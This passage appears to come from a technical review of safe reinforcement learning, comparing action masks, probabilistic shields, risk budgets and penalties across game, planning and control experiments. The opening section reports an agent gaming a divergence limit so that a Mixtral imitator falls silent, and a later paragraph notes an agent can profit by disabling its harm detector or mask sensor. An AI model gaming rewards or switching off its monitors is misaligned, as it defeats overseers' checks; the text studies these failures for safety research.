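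More training data helps only as simple events occur for the first time, so that the simplest event yet to occur becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. A safe limit on divergence can therefore hardly be relaxed as the data accumulates.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open-weight language model, as both the reference policy and a student. The agent played a teacher talking to the student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Its total divergence from the reference was limited to 10 or 20 per 256-token episode. With a limit of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. It used most of its allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted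 more silence. With a limit of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. In pairwise comparisons, another language model chose the original Mixtral's conversations over those of the agent with a limit of 20 in 89 per cent of cases.

A budget of 10 corresponds to making one outcome certain that had a probability of 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher this silent, so the agent's behaviour had probably diverged further from that of people than from that of the model. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, silence was at least as frequent. A limit on the average divergence per token would therefore be misleading, because most of the divergence comes from the switch to silence.

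The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. It does not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general, and the failure it produced, silence, is harmless. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run, but it holds however safe the human demonstrators were, so choosing better demonstrators would not avoid the problem.

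Other measures of distance can be worse. Under a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, the agent can take an action 1 per cent of the time even if the reference never takes it. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the behaviour it imitates would give. If the people it imitates never take an action and the correct explanation is among the plausible ones, the action gets a probability of exactly zero. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. At the time, nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator.

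### Weighting actions by their chance of being safe

Masks classify every action as either permitted or forbidden, even when the designer knows only how likely it is to be safe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use the probability directly. Rules written in a logic programming language, together with sensor readings, give each action a probability of being safe. The shield multiplies the policy by it and renormalises:

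π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b P(safe|s,b) π(b|s)

When every P(safe|s,a) is 0 or 1, this is an ordinary mask.

In their example, a car's policy is to accelerate with probability 0.5, turn right with 0.2, and turn left, brake or do nothing with 0.1 each. The sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards one causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28. If turning right is safe with probability 0.5, turning left with 0.8, and braking or doing nothing with 1, the shield reduces the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.27 and the probability of a crash from 0.48 to 0.32.

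Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original. But a 32 per cent risk is high for a car that could brake, and a mask that permitted only actions at least 95 per cent likely to be safe would have reduced it to zero. Unless P is zero, training can undo the reweighting. If a very rewarding action is 10 per cent likely to be safe, training can cancel the shield's effect on it by raising its logit by log 10, or about 2.3. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss, equal to the negative log of the probability that the shielded policy acts safely. The program can compute this penalty for all actions at once, so the agent can learn about a dangerous action without taking it.

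They tested the method on two grid games and a car-racing game, with five runs per setting. With slightly noisy sensors, it had 51 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 24.5 per cent fewer than an agent with a hard shield, and its rewards were slightly higher. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of using probabilities, because the hard-shielded agent also differed in learning from the naive gradient, which leaves the mask out.

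In the racing game, the hard shield caused 18 per cent more violations than no shield, even with perfect sensors. The sensors detected nearby grass but did not account for the car's momentum, so an action that looked safe could still carry the car off the track. This problem arises when a mask blocks only the final action that causes a violation.

Looking further ahead reduced violations but soon became slow. In the Pacman-like game, the normalised violation score fell from 0.82 with a one-step lookahead to 0.57 with three steps. With four steps, each evaluation took 27 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for one step.

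*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this calculation by learning how safe longer behaviours are, such as driving to the next junction. The probability that a behaviour is safe is the product of the probabilities that each step is safe, averaged over the ways the behaviour might unfold. A behaviour with ten steps that are each 99 per cent safe is therefore about 90 per cent safe. The program learns these probabilities from experience, much as an agent learns values, and uses them to reweight the behaviours.

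In a simulated city, with ten runs per setting, an agent that learned the figures during training had 83 per cent fewer violations on the larger map than one trained with a Lagrangian method. An agent that learned them beforehand had almost none. The tests assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors, and learning the figures beforehand requires someone to collect the data.

### Risk budgets

A shield that forbids all risk can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield cannot, in general, do both when the designer allows some risk. Suppose an agent is sent at random to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a door that kills the agent if opened, and the designer allows a 50 per cent risk of death. A policy that opens the door in only one of the rooms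 is acceptable, but a policy that opens it in both always kills the agent. When the agent is in one room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other. To guarantee safety, the shield must therefore block at least one door, which interferes with the acceptable policy that opens only that door.

Such limits are easier to enforce when the method tracks how much risk the agent has already allotted. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does this by giving the agent a budget for its expected future cost. The method learns from experience the lowest cost that can follow each action, so it needs neither a model nor the simulator that the earlier shield with a risk budget used. For each action it might take, the agent proposes both a probability and a budget to carry into the next state. If the average proposed budget is too high, the shield mixes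 in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 0.10 and costs are not discounted. It proposes one action with a budget of 0.20 and a probability of 60 per cent, and another with a budget of 0.05 and a probability of 40 per cent. The average budget is therefore 0.14. If the safest action has a cost of 0.02, the shield executes it a third of the time and follows the agent's proposal otherwise, which brings the average to 0.10.

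Like the earlier shield, this one allows policies that a mask would block. In one example, the best policy takes a costly action half the time, which reaches the cost limit.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the agent has learned the lowest costs. If its largest error over all states and actions is Δ, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for costs. With Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible excess is 2, which is tolerable if the limit is 10 but not if it is 0.05. Δ is also hard to measure. The proof that shielding does not exclude the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

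Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated robot tasks, with three runs each and cost limits of 5 or 10. It stayed below the limit throughout on two running tasks, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On the two tasks that involved steering around hazards, its average cost was below the limit, but some individual runs approached or exceeded it. One of the two Lagrangian methods did about as well on one running task, but both exceeded the limit on most of the other tasks. The limits apply to average cost, so an agent that meets them may still act unsafely in a particular episode.

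### Where penalties do better

Penalties need no model of the environment, because the designer only has to recognise harm when it happens. For a robot with many joints, computing the safe action set may be impossible, but detecting a fall is easy. However, the agent must not be able to disable the detector. If switching it off loses less reward than the expected penalty, the agent gains by doing so, much as the masked agent gains by disabling the mask's sensor.

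Unlike a mask, a penalty also trains the network to avoid danger, and the network may apply what it has learned to similar situations. This makes a penalty useful against dangers the designer forgot to list, as long as the harm they cause still triggers it.

When harm is minor, the designer may want a trade-off. Suppose a shortcut saves a delivery robot time worth 3 points but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a repairable scratch, for which the penalty is 2 points. The expected penalty is only 0.2 points, so the robot should take the shortcut. A mask that forbids any risk of a scratch would lose 2.8 points per trip on average. Heck and colleagues point out that a shield this strict blocks every action with even a tiny chance of eventual failure, and may therefore block most actions.

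Penalties can also be better when nobody is sure which actions are safe. In the example of the ten rooms, an agent that is penalised for actual harm, rather than constrained by a mask, can go through the door, find that nothing bad happens and explore the rest. If the door is dangerous, the agent learns this only by being harmed, which is acceptable for scratches but not for disasters.

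## Experiments in games and planning tasks: masks against penalties

In 2020, Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent controls a base and a worker. It earns 1 point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back to the base. A game lasts at most 200 steps. At each step, the agent selects a unit by choosing a cell on the map, then chooses a type of action and details such as a direction. Usually only two cells contain a unit it can command, so a randomly chosen cell is valid one time in 8 on the smallest map (4 by 4 cells) and one time in 288 on the largest (24 by 24).

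Some agents trained with a mask that ruled out invalid units and invalid attack targets. The mask did not cover the other six parts of the action, so these agents could still, for example, order a worker to harvest an empty cell. Other agents trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds per setting. The table gives their average scores at the end of training.

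| Map | Mask | Best penalty | Trained with the mask, tested without it | Naive masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 | 40 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1 | 17.3 | 40 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 38.5 |

The masked agents earned their first point after about 250 to 400 training steps, while the agents without a mask took about 2,000 to 17,000. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask, but a penalty of 1 led to a score of zero.

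On the 10 × 10 and 16 × 16 maps, agents penalised for invalid choices almost never picked an invalid unit by the end of training, while unpenalised agents did so about 190 times a game. But the penalised agents also harvested almost nothing. An agent can avoid penalties by picking its base and telling it to do nothing, and it probably finds this out long before it has harvested enough to learn that harvesting is rewarded. With a penalty of 1 on the largest map, an agent acting at random loses about 199 points a game, five times what it could gain by harvesting.

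Invalid actions never earned any reward in this game, so any penalty above zero was enough to make them a bad choice. The penalties failed on the larger maps because the agents explored too little. The experiment does not show whether a penalty can deter agents from an action that earns reward.

### Acting without the mask

Huang and Ontañón also tested the masked agents with the mask removed. On the largest map, these agents selected invalid units in about 150 of their 200 steps but still scored 17.4. An agent acting at random would select invalid units in about 199 steps.

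The masked logits received no direct updates, so this partial success probably came from the worker's logit, which rises whenever choosing the worker is rewarded. A higher logit helps less on a larger map. If training has raised the worker's logit 5 above those of all other cells, the agent without the mask picks the worker 91 per cent of the time on a map with 16 cells, but only about 21 per cent on a map with 576.

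The last column of the table shows naive masking, which leaves the mask out of the gradient. Agents trained this way scored as well as the correctly masked ones on most maps. On the smallest map, they even learned to cross to the other side and harvest more resources there. But on the largest map, they needed 49 per cent of the training steps to reach a score of 40, while the correctly masked agents needed 18 per cent.

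In *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hou, Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same four map sizes with twice as many training steps. The correctly masked agents again learned fastest, but their scores then fluctuated and averaged about 34. With a penalty of 0.01, agents scored more than 30 on the two smallest maps and beat the masked agents on the smallest. In the 2020 experiment, the same penalty had led to a score of 0.5 on the 10 × 10 map, so the mask's advantage there depends partly on the length of training or on details of the program. Penalties failed again on the two largest maps.

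The results without the mask differed even more from those of 2020. Hou and colleagues' correctly masked agents barely worked on the smallest map once the mask was removed, and earned nothing on the others. Hou and colleagues do not explain the difference. In masked training, the logits of forbidden actions depend only on their initial values and on side effects of updates to shared weights, so an agent's behaviour without its mask may well vary from one program to another.

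Agents trained with naive masking still scored about 30 without the mask. Hou and colleagues conclude from the difference between the naive and correct gradients that naive masking improves the masked and unmasked policies together. But that difference can make invalid actions more likely, as in the four-action example with negative rewards, so naive masking does not guarantee good results without the mask.

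A third version, which samples from the masked policy but trains the unmasked one, did best when the mask was removed. It uses PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities to correct for the difference between the two policies. PPO's clipping may explain why this works. At first, the unmasked policy gives little probability to the valid actions, so the ratio is far below 1 and clipping removes the gradient for actions with negative advantages. The remaining updates all raise the logit of a valid action and lower the logits of the rest, including the invalid ones. As invalid actions become rare, the ratio approaches 1 and normal learning resumes. This fits Hou and colleagues' measurements, in which the divergence between the two policies was large at first and then shrank.

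An agent can also lose its mask by accident. sb3-contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a public implementation of masked PPO, requires the mask during training but makes it optional afterwards, so the agent acts without one if a designer forgets to supply it.

### Why unmasked agents lose actions they will need

The μRTS experiments show that unmasked agents can fail, but they do not isolate the cause. Zabounidis and colleagues identify one cause, which they call valid action suppression. An agent that learns not to "descend" in a corridor, where the action is invalid, also becomes less likely to descend at a staircase, where it is valid, because the policy uses the same weights in both states.

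Their theorem covers policies whose logits are linear in a set of features:

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers describing the state, w_a is a list of weights for action a, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a neural network, φ(s) corresponds to the output of the last hidden layer. The theorem applies to an action a that is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in a new state s\*.

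It needs two conditions. The dominance condition is the familiar one that the invalid action has a lower Q-value than the best valid one in every visited state. Its advantage A(s,a) is then negative, so each update moves w_a away from the features of the visited states. The alignment condition requires that the new state resembles the visited ones:

φ(s\*) · E[c(s)φ(s)] > 0, where c(s) = π(a|s) |A(s,a)|

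The average is over visited states, and c(s) gives more weight to states where the agent still often tries the action or where the action does more harm. With a learning rate η, each update lowers the action's logit in the new state by

κ = η φ(s\*) · E[c(s)φ(s)]

Lowering one logit would not matter if the others fell by the same amount. But a policy-gradient update changes the logits by amounts that add up to zero, so their average in the new state stays constant. The exponential function is convex, so the sum of exponentials in the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. If all n actions start with equal probability and K is the sum of κ over all updates so far, the probability of the action in the new state is at most

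π(a|s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

Suppose all corridor states have the same feature vector, the staircase has a different one, both vectors have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8. When the logit of "descend" falls by 1 in the corridor, it falls by 0.8 at the staircase. With 43 equally likely actions, the probability of "descend" starts at 0.023. Once its logit has fallen by 6.8 in the corridor, its probability at the staircase is at most about 0.0001. If the dot product were 0, the logit at the staircase would not change.

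In the abstract of the version for an August 2026 conference, Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decline as exponential in the number of training steps. But the bound is exponential in K, and K may grow more and more slowly, because each update adds an amount proportional to the action's probability in the visited states, which is falling. If the new state has the same features as the visited ones and the advantage stays constant, K grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the bound falls roughly in inverse proportion to that number.

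The conference version also gives a less favourable account of entropy bonuses. An earlier version derived a minimum probability of

exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ)))

where r_max is the largest reward and β the weight of the bonus. With r_max = 1 and the settings of their largest network, β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999, this is e^(−500,000), which is zero for all practical purposes. The newer abstract explains that the bonus has no direct effect in states the agent has not visited. It opposes suppression only after the agent reaches the state, and only once the action has become rare.

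### Measuring suppression in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues tested the theory in Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and moves down through nine floors. The game has 43 actions, of which five to eight are usually valid. "Descend" is valid only on a ladder leading down, and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. The agents trained for a billion steps, with four random seeds and three types of network.

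With the largest network and no mask, the agent's probability of choosing "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. It then stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, which kept the agent from reaching the lower floors. Early in training, the unmasked agent chose valid actions on fewer than 15 per cent of its steps, about as often as an agent choosing at random. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks, the unmasked agent's probability of opening a closed door when next to it fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. For the masked agents, both probabilities stayed at about 0.5 or higher.

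The unmasked agents eventually recovered most of the lost ground. The table shows average returns in Craftax after training.

| Network | No mask | True mask | True mask plus validity prediction | The same agent using its predicted mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 26.9 | 30.4 | 28.7 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent | 36.7 | 38.3 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid (the largest) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 43.2 |

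With the largest network, the mask raised the final return by only about 4 per cent. In a simpler version of the game, the unmasked agent with this network did slightly better than the masked one (19.2 against 18.9). In the MiniHack corridor, both agents reached the maximum return of 1, the masked agent after 63 per cent of its training and the unmasked agent after 84 per cent. Suppression therefore mainly delayed learning, which matters more when training time is short.

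The Craftax experiment by Zabounidis and colleagues had no penalties, although they write that masks consistently outperform them. An invalid action there has no effect and only wastes a step. According to their theorem, a penalty should make suppression worse, because it makes the action's advantage more negative and so increases κ. This fits the 2020 result on the smallest map, where the largest penalty did worst. Suppression could also affect an action that is unsafe in most places but necessary in a few. For example, an agent that has often been penalised for opening valves may hardly ever try the one it needs to open.

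### Predicting which actions are valid

A mask prevents suppression but does not train the network to recognise when an action is valid. In the largest network, the features for states where "descend" was valid had a correlation of about 0.8 with those for states where it was invalid. In a separate run, a masked agent's network gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid, and only the mask prevented the agent from choosing it.

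Zabounidis and colleagues train the network to predict a mask that can replace the true one. They give it an extra output for each action, which estimates the probability that the action is valid. These outputs share the policy's hidden layers, so the layers have to represent the difference between a corridor and a staircase. The predicted mask permits every action with an estimate above 0.5.

The training loss weights each possible error by how much it would change the policy. Wrongly forbidding an action that the agent would often choose therefore counts far more than an error about one it would never choose. With the largest network, the agent scored 43.2 under its predicted mask, compared with 21.2 for an agent trained with a standard loss for rare categories.

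Replacing the true mask with the predicted one lowered the score of the agent with validity prediction from 48.8 to 43.2, a drop of about 11 per cent. Zabounidis and colleagues give the drop as 2 per cent, but they compare 43.2 with 43.9, the score of the agent trained with no mask. Their claim that validity prediction also helps agents that keep the true mask holds clearly for only one of the three networks. For the other two, the average return in Craftax was slightly lower than with the mask alone.

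A further test added the prediction outputs to an agent trained without a mask. This agent learned more slowly at first, but it predicted which actions were valid just as accurately and ended with about the same return under predicted masks. In this test, the benefit of training with a mask was faster early learning. A predicted mask also lets people see which actions the network classifies as valid and correct its mistakes.

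The predictions were 99 per cent accurate, but most actions are invalid at any moment, so a program that called every action invalid would be right more than 80 per cent of the time. If errors were independent, a 1 per cent error rate across 43 actions would produce at least one mistake on about 35 per cent of steps. Most mistakes in Craftax waste a step or briefly remove an option, but in a safety mask, wrongly permitting a single action could cause an accident.

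### The score of −0.9

Agents trained with a mask but without the prediction outputs scored −0.9 in Craftax when they ran without the true mask. This looks like a complete failure, whereas Huang and Ontañón's agents kept 43 to 84 per cent of their score.

The two tests may not have measured the same thing. Huang and Ontañón removed the mask and let the agent sample from its own probabilities. Zabounidis and colleagues list −0.9 among the results for predicted masks, but the agents with that result had no outputs for predicting a mask. In an appendix, they attribute the collapse to the missing outputs, but they do not specify anywhere in the paper which mask, if any, the agents used instead.

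All three networks scored −0.9 over 10,240 episodes per seed, with almost no variation between seeds. Craftax subtracts 0.1 for each lost health point and the player starts with nine, so an agent that dies without achieving anything, for example by standing still, scores exactly −0.9. An agent that only wasted many of its steps would probably still collect some wood now and then, which counts as an achievement. A meaningless mask could have caused the −0.9 scores, but the published details are not enough to confirm this.

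Craftax would be a harsher test than μRTS even with the same procedure. In the μRTS task, the opponent's units never move and a wasted step only loses time, whereas a Craftax agent that wastes steps can starve or be killed by monsters. The μRTS mask covered two of the eight parts of each action, so the agents learned the other six without a mask. The Craftax mask covered the whole action and blocked steps into lava, so the agent never learned to avoid them.

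Other results support the finding that agents can come to depend on a mask. In the MiniHack corridor, masked agents' returns fell from between 0.9 and 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3 under the same unclear procedure. Hou and colleagues' agents earned nothing on three of four maps after their mask was removed. The loss has ranged from 16 per cent, on Huang and Ontañón's smallest map, to 100 per cent, so a designer who may have to remove a mask needs to test that particular agent without it first.

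### Removing an action from the whole task

Designers of game-playing agents often remove an action everywhere instead of masking it in particular states. In Minecraft competitions, many removed "sneak", which the task did not require, and "backward", because an untrained agent otherwise keeps stepping back and forth. Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki (2020), in *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such changes help.

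In a simple task, the agent had to reach a goal on an empty field. Agents that could turn and drive forward learned more slowly when they could also move backward or sideways. Adding buttons that did nothing also slowed learning, especially when the agent had to pick one button from a single list rather than make a separate choice for each button.

The benefit largely disappeared in Atari games. Kanervisto and colleagues compared the full set of 18 actions with the smaller set that each game needs, using five random seeds, and found no clear difference on average. In the racing game Enduro, agents with the full set did better even though the extra actions added no new abilities, possibly because duplicate actions change what an untrained agent does. If one of three buttons accelerates the car, an agent pressing buttons at random accelerates a third of the time. Adding a second accelerate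 button raises that to half.

The size of the reduction in available actions may explain much of the difference from μRTS. Cutting 18 actions to nine doubles the chance of picking a useful one at random, whereas the mask on units in the largest μRTS map raised the chance of picking a valid unit from one in 288 to 100%.

### Masks on actions that might have paid

Almost all the masked actions in these games were useless. In Craftax, even stepping into lava, which kills the agent, earns no reward. The experiments therefore cannot show how well a mask or a penalty keeps an agent from an action that would earn reward, like taking the coin at the foot of the cliff, or how much reward the agent loses by avoiding it.

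Stappert and colleagues come closer, because some of their masks forbid actions that may be the best available. They turned human rules of thumb into masks for three planning problems. They trained one policy per setting, so small differences between their results may be due to chance.

In a car factory's paint shop, the agent stores cars in several lanes and retrieves them in a new order, so that the painting machine changes colour as rarely as possible. The agent without a mask lost 10 points for each invalid move, ten times the reward for retrieving a car of the right colour. It took 500,000 steps to reach a positive total reward, while an agent with a mask on invalid moves had a positive total from its first episode. Further masks enforced rules devised by people, such as always retrieving a car that matches the current colour. With all the masks and the largest storage area, the agent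 caused about half as many colour changes as the unmasked agent. In the smallest storage area, the masks made almost no difference.

In the second problem, the agent must keep a company's electricity use below a limit. It may switch off the air conditioning for 15 minutes at a time, but only three times a day, and it learns at the end of the day whether it succeeded. An agent that switches it off at random half the time uses up its three chances in the first 90 minutes on average. It then fails every day and always receives the same reward, so it has nothing to learn from.

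Stappert and colleagues' mask permitted switching off only when the forecast for the next period was above a threshold. Without the mask, or with a threshold of 0.6 or less, no agent succeeded. With perfect forecasts, agents with a threshold of 0.8 succeeded on 56 per cent of days, and those with a threshold of 1.0 or 1.2 succeeded every day. With the least accurate forecasts, agents with a threshold of 1.2 succeeded on 34 per cent of days. But the limit was 1.24, so a mask with a threshold of 1.2 already gives the agent most of the solution.

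In the third problem, the agent manages a warehouse and decides how much stock to order. Holding an item for one period costs 1, and each sale lost to empty shelves costs either 1 or 4. A well-known rule is to order enough to bring the stock, including orders on their way, up to a fixed level. One mask permitted only orders within 10 items of the amount given by this rule, and another permitted only orders of at least that amount. The table gives the average cost per period.

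| Cost of a lost sale | Delivery time | No mask | Orders close to the rule | Orders at least as large as the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 1 | Random | 3.27 | 3.56 | 3.79 |
| 4 | Fixed | 5.33 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
| 4 | Random | 8.31 | 7.93 | 8.11 |

Both masks reduced costs by up to 5 per cent when lost sales were expensive, but raised them by up to 16 per cent when lost sales were cheap. The rule approaches the best possible policy only as lost sales become very expensive, so the masks ruled out better actions when they were cheap. The mask that raised costs most blocks only orders smaller than the rule recommends, which suggests that the unmasked agent saved money by placing some of those orders. Stappert and colleagues did not test a penalty for departing from the rule, which would have let the agent place a smaller order whenever the saving exceeded the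 penalty.

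## Experiments in control tasks: masking, replacing and projecting unsafe actions

Control tasks, such as keeping a drone in the air, test safety filters more directly than most games do, because a wrong action can cause a crash, not just waste a step. Many of these tasks have continuous actions, such as the thrust of a motor, so the designer can't list the forbidden ones one by one.

The first shield experiments used small grid worlds. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues turned rules written in temporal logic into an automaton, which their shield used to check the agent's ranked list of actions. If no action on the list was safe, the shield chose a safe one at random. The agent then learned from the executed action, though they suggested that it could also learn from the rejected proposal. Krasowski and colleagues note that the time needed to build such an automaton grows exponentially with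 the number of states, which limits the method to small problems. They also describe a 2020 study by Könighofer and colleagues in which shielded agents needed less experience and performed better in simulated cruise control.

### A benchmark with five algorithms

Researchers at first tested each kind of filter on different tasks, so the results didn't show which worked best. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on the same two tasks: balancing a pendulum upright and keeping a drone hovering at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The drone can move only in a vertical plane, so six numbers describe its state and two describe each action.

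All the filters used the same controlled-invariant set of safe states, computed for disturbances within known bounds. The agents trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone, with ten random seeds per setting. There were five algorithms:

- PPO with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions, both on-policy
- DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network
- TD3, an off-policy method that learns one definite action for each state and adds noise to explore
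- SAC, an off-policy method that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random

No filtered agent left the safe set, as the theory predicts when the model is right, but the filters differed in how well the agents did their task. The table gives average scores on the drone task after training for three of the algorithms, where 0 would be perfect.

| Filter | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
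|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Mask | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| The same, with a penalty for each correction | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| The same, with a penalty for each correction | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement did best during training, and a penalty for each correction improved it further. In the final tests, however, the ranking depended on the algorithm. With TD3, the mask did best and the penalty made replacement slightly worse. With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 with or without the penalty. The penalty helped replacement mainly with PPO, where scores also varied most between runs.

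The choice of substitute also matters. Krasowski and colleagues also tried replacing unsafe proposals with a backup controller's action. With discrete PPO, this scored −0.34 without a penalty and −0.19 with one. Without the penalty, it did much worse than substituting a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues cite work by Ceusters and colleagues on energy management that found the opposite, so neither substitute is better in general.

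### Which action the learner hears about

On the drone task, the results of discrete PPO depended more on which action the program credited after a correction than on which filter it used. The table shows the results when the filter replaced unsafe actions with a random safe action. "Both" means that the program records the proposed action with a penalty and the executed action without one.

| Action credited | Discrete PPO: score | Discrete PPO: steps corrected | TD3: score | TD3: steps corrected |
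|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | −0.13 | 2% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Proposed, with a penalty | −0.11 | 0% | −0.21 | 13% |
| Executed | −0.42 | 82% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Both | −0.38 | 32% | −0.21 | 6% |

Training on the executed action instead of the one the policy chose ruined PPO's performance but made almost no difference to TD3. This supports the view that only off-policy methods should learn from actions their own policy did not choose.

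The earlier steering example, with 30 degrees as the sharpest safe turn, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the policy draws its angles from a normal distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5. It proposes 42 degrees, and the filter executes a random safe angle of 10 degrees instead. A policy-gradient update moves the mean in proportion to

(a − mean) / (standard deviation)²

multiplied by the advantage. For the proposed angle this factor is 2/25 = 0.08. For the executed angle it is −30/25 = −1.2, which is 15 times as large and has the opposite sign. If the turn went better than expected, the update pulls the mean sharply towards safe angles. If it went worse, the update pushes the mean away from 10 degrees and further into the unsafe range. The policy hardly ever proposes 10 degrees, so it has no other samples like this one to balance the update.

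The risk is smaller with projection, because the executed action is closer to the proposed one. Crediting the executed action helped agents trained with projection on average across the five algorithms, but it lowered the final scores of those trained with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues recommend crediting the proposed action and adding a penalty where possible, but they warn that the penalty may need careful tuning in other tasks.

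### Masks for continuous actions

A stochastic policy over continuous actions has a probability density, and any single angle already has a probability of zero. A mask therefore has to remove whole regions of actions. Krasowski and colleagues do this by rescaling. Their mask squeezes the full range of actions onto the safe range:

executed = (proposed − min A) × (width of safe range / width of A) + min of safe range

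If the full range A runs from −90 to 90 degrees and the safe range from −30 to 30, a proposal of 90 degrees becomes 30, 45 becomes 15, and 15 becomes 5. Even safe proposals change, but different proposals always produce different actions, so the learner can tell them apart.

This method requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the true safe range is −30 to 90 degrees, the mask allows only turns from −30 to 30 and forbids the safe turns between 30 and 90. With several controls, the safe set must also be a box whose sides line up with the controls.

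*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) removes these restrictions with three masks that work for any convex safe set of a suitable form. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

The ray mask scales a proposed action's distance from c, the centre of the safe set. The scaling factor is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set divided by the distance from c to the edge of the full range, both measured in the direction of the proposal. In the steering example, c is 30 degrees. To the left of c, the safe range extends 60 degrees and the full range 120, so the mask halves the distance from c and a proposal of −30 degrees becomes 0. To the right, both ranges end at 90 degrees, so proposals stay the same.

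The gradient needs no correction. Halving the distances doubles the probability density on the left, which adds log 2 to the log-probability. That constant does not depend on the network's weights, so its gradient is zero and

∇ log π_masked(executed) = ∇ log π(proposed)

The generator mask describes the safe set as a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and several vectors called generators. Each point in it is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1. The network outputs these numbers instead of the action itself. This suits a drone with two rotors, whose lift depends on the sum of the thrusts and whose tilt depends on their difference. The safe set is therefore a slanted shape that a box fits badly.

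If there are more arrows than controls, different choices by the network can produce the same action, and the ordinary gradient is no longer right. Writing G for the matrix of arrows, and μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the network's choices, the correct gradient with respect to μ is

Gᵀ(GΣGᵀ)⁻¹(executed − c − Gμ)

Suppose one control has two arrows of length 1, c is 0, and the network's two numbers have means of 0 and variances of 1. If the numbers drawn are 0.5 and −0.5, they cancel and the action is 0, which is the average action. The correct gradient is then zero, but the ordinary gradient is (0.5, −0.5) because it depends on the difference between the two numbers, which had no effect on the action.

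The distributional mask, the direct counterpart of a mask on discrete actions, sets the density to zero outside the safe set and rescales the rest. Sampling then requires a random walk inside the safe set. The number of steps is the cube of the number of controls, so six controls need 216 steps for every action. As with discrete actions, the correct gradient subtracts ∇ log P, where P is now the probability of the safe set under the unmasked policy. Stolz and colleagues could not compute this term for their sets and left it out, which amounts to naive masking. They suggest that this omission may explain why the agents with this mask learned somewhat more slowly.

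The experiments tested the masks with PPO and ten random seeds on four tasks: moving to a goal around an obstacle, hovering in two dimensions, hovering in three dimensions, and walking on two simulated legs. In the walking task, the mask limited the total power of six joint motors. The table shows average scores after training.

| Task | Share of actions permitted | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask | Distributional mask |
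|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 70% | −71 | −60 | −20 | 19 | −14 |
| Drone, 2D | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Drone, 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Walking | 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 | Too slow to test |

Masks and replacement did about equally well on the drones, but masks were far better on the other two tasks. Based on the first three tasks, Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks beat replacement when the share of permitted actions is not too small, but the walking task does not fit this pattern. There, an agent choosing at random has 92 per cent of its proposals replaced by random actions, so its own choices hardly affect what happens, which may be why replacement did so poorly.

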